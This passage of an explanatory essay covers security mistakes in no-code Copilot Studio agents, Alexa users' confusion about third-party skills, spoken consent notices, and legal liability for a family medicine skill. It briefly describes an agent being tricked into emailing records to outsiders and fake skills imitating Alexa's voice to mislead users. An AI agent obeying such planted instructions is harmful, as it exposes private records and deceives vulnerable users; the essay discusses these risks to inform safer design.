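| Mistake | Possible result in a care home |
|---|---|
| Sharing the agent with the whole organisation | Kitchen staff can ask about residents' medicines |
| Letting people use it without signing in | Anyone with the link can ask |
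| Running it with the builder's own access | Every user can reach whatever records the nurse who built it can |
| Typing a password into its settings | Anyone who can read the settings can copy the password |
| Letting it choose who receives its emails | An attacker can trick it into sending records to an outsider |
| Leaving it without an owner | The nurse leaves, and nobody updates the doses |

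One agent can combine several of these mistakes. In Microsoft's example, a member of a support team connects a help-desk agent to a company database to look up customer information, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it.

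Microsoft does not report how often each mistake occurs, and it sells the security software it recommends for finding them. Its account of the default settings is also confusing. It says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's access by default, but also that builders sometimes leave an agent with the builder's own access because that is the default for certain tools. An administrator should therefore check each tool's setting.

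Administrators also need reliable records of what builders change. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for about four weeks in 2025, Copilot Studio did not log some changes to agents' sharing and sign-in settings, and that part of the problem returned after Microsoft fixed it.

### Who users think they are talking to

A warning that a skill comes from a third party will mean little to people who think Amazon makes every skill. In the 2022 study *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?*, active Alexa users listened to and tried real skills. Most wrongly assumed that Amazon had developed the third-party ones, and they could not correctly tell which skills Alexa would open automatically. The study also tested several spoken signals of a skill's type and concluded that users would benefit from them.

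An earlier survey of 237 people, *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, measured the confusion in more detail:

| What participants read, saw or heard | Result |
|---|---|
| The statement that Amazon programs everything Alexa says | 62.4% thought it was true |
| A third-party bedtime story that asked for the listener's name | 41.4% thought only Amazon would learn the name |
| A third-party skill with baseball scores | 33.3% recognised it as third-party |
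| A fake skill that pretended to set parental controls | 3.0% recognised it as third-party |
| A fake message about a Wi-Fi fault | 88.6% thought it came from Alexa itself |

The researchers explained third-party skills before testing the last three examples, so telling people once that such skills exist is not enough. The fake Wi-Fi message told listeners to hold down a button, which would have started a hard reset of the speaker. Even among the 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 56.1% wrongly thought only Amazon would learn the name in the bedtime story.

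Written permission requests have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 124 Alexa users in 2020 and asked who had requested the permissions that skills use; 71% said Amazon or Alexa, and nobody chose the correct answer, the third-party skill. Only 9.2% had read the descriptions of the permissions. When the researchers showed them the request to set reminders, 46.3% chose the description of a different permission, for notifications. The researchers warn that notifications can be more intrusive than reminders, because users usually set reminders themselves, while third parties generate notifications and users may not be able to control them.

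Most people in these surveys were students and online workers, who probably know more about technology than the average Alexa user. Someone like Rosa may find it even harder to tell that her son, rather than Amazon, wrote what she is hearing.

### Spoken warnings

Sabir and colleagues looked for a warning that people would accept. They interviewed 21 Alexa users, then made videos of a to-do skill with 20 different spoken notices. Each notice lasted about ten seconds and said that the skill was about to ask for personal information, or had just asked for it, and that its third-party developers would receive the answer. The skill asked for a phone number, which it needed to send reminders, in half of the versions, and for a home address, which it didn't need, in the rest.

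The researchers showed five of the notices to each of 160 people, who rated how much they would like Alexa to adopt them:

- When the skill needed the information, the highest-rated notice came before the question and let the conversation continue. It averaged 4.03 out of 5.
- When the skill didn't need the information, the highest-rated notice also came first, but it waited for the user's permission. It averaged 3.93.

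Participants preferred Alexa's usual voice to a different one, and the choice of voice affected their ratings more than anything else the researchers varied. But the usual voice is the easiest for a dishonest skill to copy. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (2022) points out that a skill could perfectly imitate Alexa's own request for consent without involving Alexa. A second voice is an obvious remedy, but people might take it for a separate assistant. A light or phone notification that only Amazon can control would be harder to fake, though someone across the room might not notice it.

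The ratings show which notices people liked but don't measure whether the notices protected them. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to give a real phone number, and participants watched five videos rather than hearing a warning every day. Some interviewees expected to start ignoring frequent warnings. If Rosa's Medicines asked "Have you taken it now?" three times a day, with a ten-second notice each time, Rosa would spend about three hours a year listening to the notice. It would be better to play the notice the first time, and again only if the skill asked for something new.

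A warning about who is asking also doesn't help Rosa judge whether an answer is correct. She could know that Daniel built the skill and still take the old dose it reads out.

### What a warning can do for a child

A spoken warning can help a child if an adult is listening. For example, a parent who hears that a quiz is about to ask for a name can step in. The warning could also give the child a simple instruction, such as "Ask a grown-up before you answer."

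A warning can't make an unsuitable story suitable for a young child, or give the child an adult's understanding of what a third-party developer might do with a name. A child's "yes" also isn't a parent's consent. One of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees noted that anyone in a room can answer a spoken request, so even if a skill waits for permission after a notice, a six-year-old could give it. The study included only adults, so it doesn't show how children would react.

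It is safer not to let a skill ask children for their names. A template for children's quizzes can leave out any way to collect a name, and a skill that needs one can send the request to a parent's phone. Neither method relies on the child's judgement, though the second protects children less if a parent approves every request without reading it.

### Three laws and one medicine skill

Suppose Rosa's Medicines gives the wrong dose, and the person who follows it ends up in hospital. Daniel built the skill, Amazon or another company hosts it, and a language model may have produced the answer. Of the three laws that could apply, only the EU's Product Liability Directive is designed to get an injured person compensation. The other two, US children's privacy law and the EU AI Act, set rules that public authorities enforce. Negligence law may also apply, but it differs between countries.

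The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting a child's personal information. These services usually have to tell parents what they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. The Act doesn't apply to Rosa's Medicines at home, because Rosa is an adult and Daniel is not running a business. Publishing the skill for other adults would not change that.

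The answer would be different if Daniel started a business with a skill that taught children to use their inhalers. If the skill asked for a child's full name and saved it, he would need a parent's consent. The Act covers information that comes from children, so it would not require consent for inhaler times that a parent had typed in. Amazon would be responsible for any recordings of children's voices that it kept. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept such recordings too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete data. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, does not hold a general app store responsible just for offering children's apps made by others.

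The EU AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, with or without charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

If Daniel fills in a template, his skill is probably not itself an AI system, because people wrote all of its answers and rules. Alexa's speech recognition is an AI system, and Amazon is its provider. If he uses an instructed agent instead, the company that supplies the agent is a provider. Daniel is not a deployer as long as only his family uses the agent, but a care home that used it for its residents would be a deployer.

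Daniel might become a provider if he published the agent under his own name. That depends on whether writing instructions for someone else's agent counts as developing a new AI system, and whether a free hobby project counts as a commercial activity, which the Act requires before a system is "placed on the market". The Act's wording does not settle either question for a case like his. As a provider, he would have to make sure people knew they were talking to an AI system unless it was obvious. He could also face heavier duties, which do not apply yet, if the agent counted as a medical device that needed outside assessment.

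### When can an injured person claim compensation?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and extends the definition of a product to software. A software developer counts as a manufacturer, which could include an individual such as Daniel. But the directive applies only to products, free or paid, supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It does not cover a skill that stays within the family, and it probably does not cover a free hobby skill in the store.

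The directive also distinguishes software from information, which is not a product according to the directive's introduction. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, under the previous directive, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

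So the claim depends partly on where the wrong dose came from. This is how the directive would probably apply if the injured person lived in the EU:

| Cause of the wrong dose | Skill kept at home | Skill published in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel typed the wrong number | No claim against Daniel | Probably no claim, because the mistake is in the information |
| The visual editor's software followed the wrong branch | Possible claim against the editor's owner | The same, and against Daniel if he publishes commercially |
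| A language model invented the dose | Possible claim against the company that supplies the agent | The same, and against Daniel if he publishes commercially |

The last row is the least certain. A court could treat an invented dose as information, like the newspaper column, or as the result of defective software. The second view seems stronger, because Daniel's list was correct and the software produced something else.

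A store can also be liable if an injured person can't identify a responsible business in the EU, asks the store to name one, and the store fails to do so within a month. This applies only if consumers can make contracts with traders through the store, and the store presented the product in a way that would make an average consumer think it came from the store or from a trader under its control.

The surveys of Alexa users could help such a case, since most participants thought Amazon was behind third-party skills. They are not enough to win it, because the participants were in the United States and a court would look at how Amazon presented the particular skill. Daniel's free skill might fall outside this rule anyway, because he is not a trader.

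### Should the platform or the builder answer for harm?

The best argument for holding the platform responsible is that it has more control. Amazon can test every published skill, and the owner of a visual editor can correct a template that thousands of builders use. Amazon also benefits when users trust a stranger's skill because it speaks in Alexa's voice. An injured user would probably get little money from Daniel, but Amazon could pay and spread the cost across its business.

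Hobbyists would have fewer opportunities under this approach. A company that had to pay for every wrong answer might ban skills about medicine or accept only builders with insurance. Daniel could then lose the private skill that helps his mother, because other people's skills pose a risk to strangers.

The best argument for holding the builder responsible is that he often knows things the platform doesn't. When Rosa's doctor changes her dose, Daniel can find out with a phone call. Amazon would have to check the skill against her medical records, which the family might reasonably refuse to share. Builders who face no consequences also have less reason to keep their answers up to date. And a platform that isn't liable for builders' mistakes can more easily let amateurs experiment.

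But liability can't deter people who don't know about it. Few of the developers in the *SkillScanner* survey always read even Amazon's own rules before building a skill. Developers who did learn about the risk might stop publishing, and the most careful hobbyists would probably stop first. Few people would buy insurance for a free skill.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the error. Daniel should answer for the doses he types and for keeping them current. The tool's owner should answer for faults in its templates and hosting, and Amazon for Alexa's own errors. The audience also matters, because legal penalties would add little to a son's reasons for getting his mother's tablets right, but a stranger who publishes medical advice may need them to take the same care.

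The hardest case is when a language model invents a dose even though Daniel has told it to answer only from his list. He can't fix the model, and a few test questions probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The company that supplies the agent can run thousands of tests, block questions about doses, or make the agent read doses from the list in fixed sentences. If the company offers the agent for health information without any such limit, it should bear most of the responsibility. Daniel should bear most of it if the company blocks questions about doses and he finds a way around the block.
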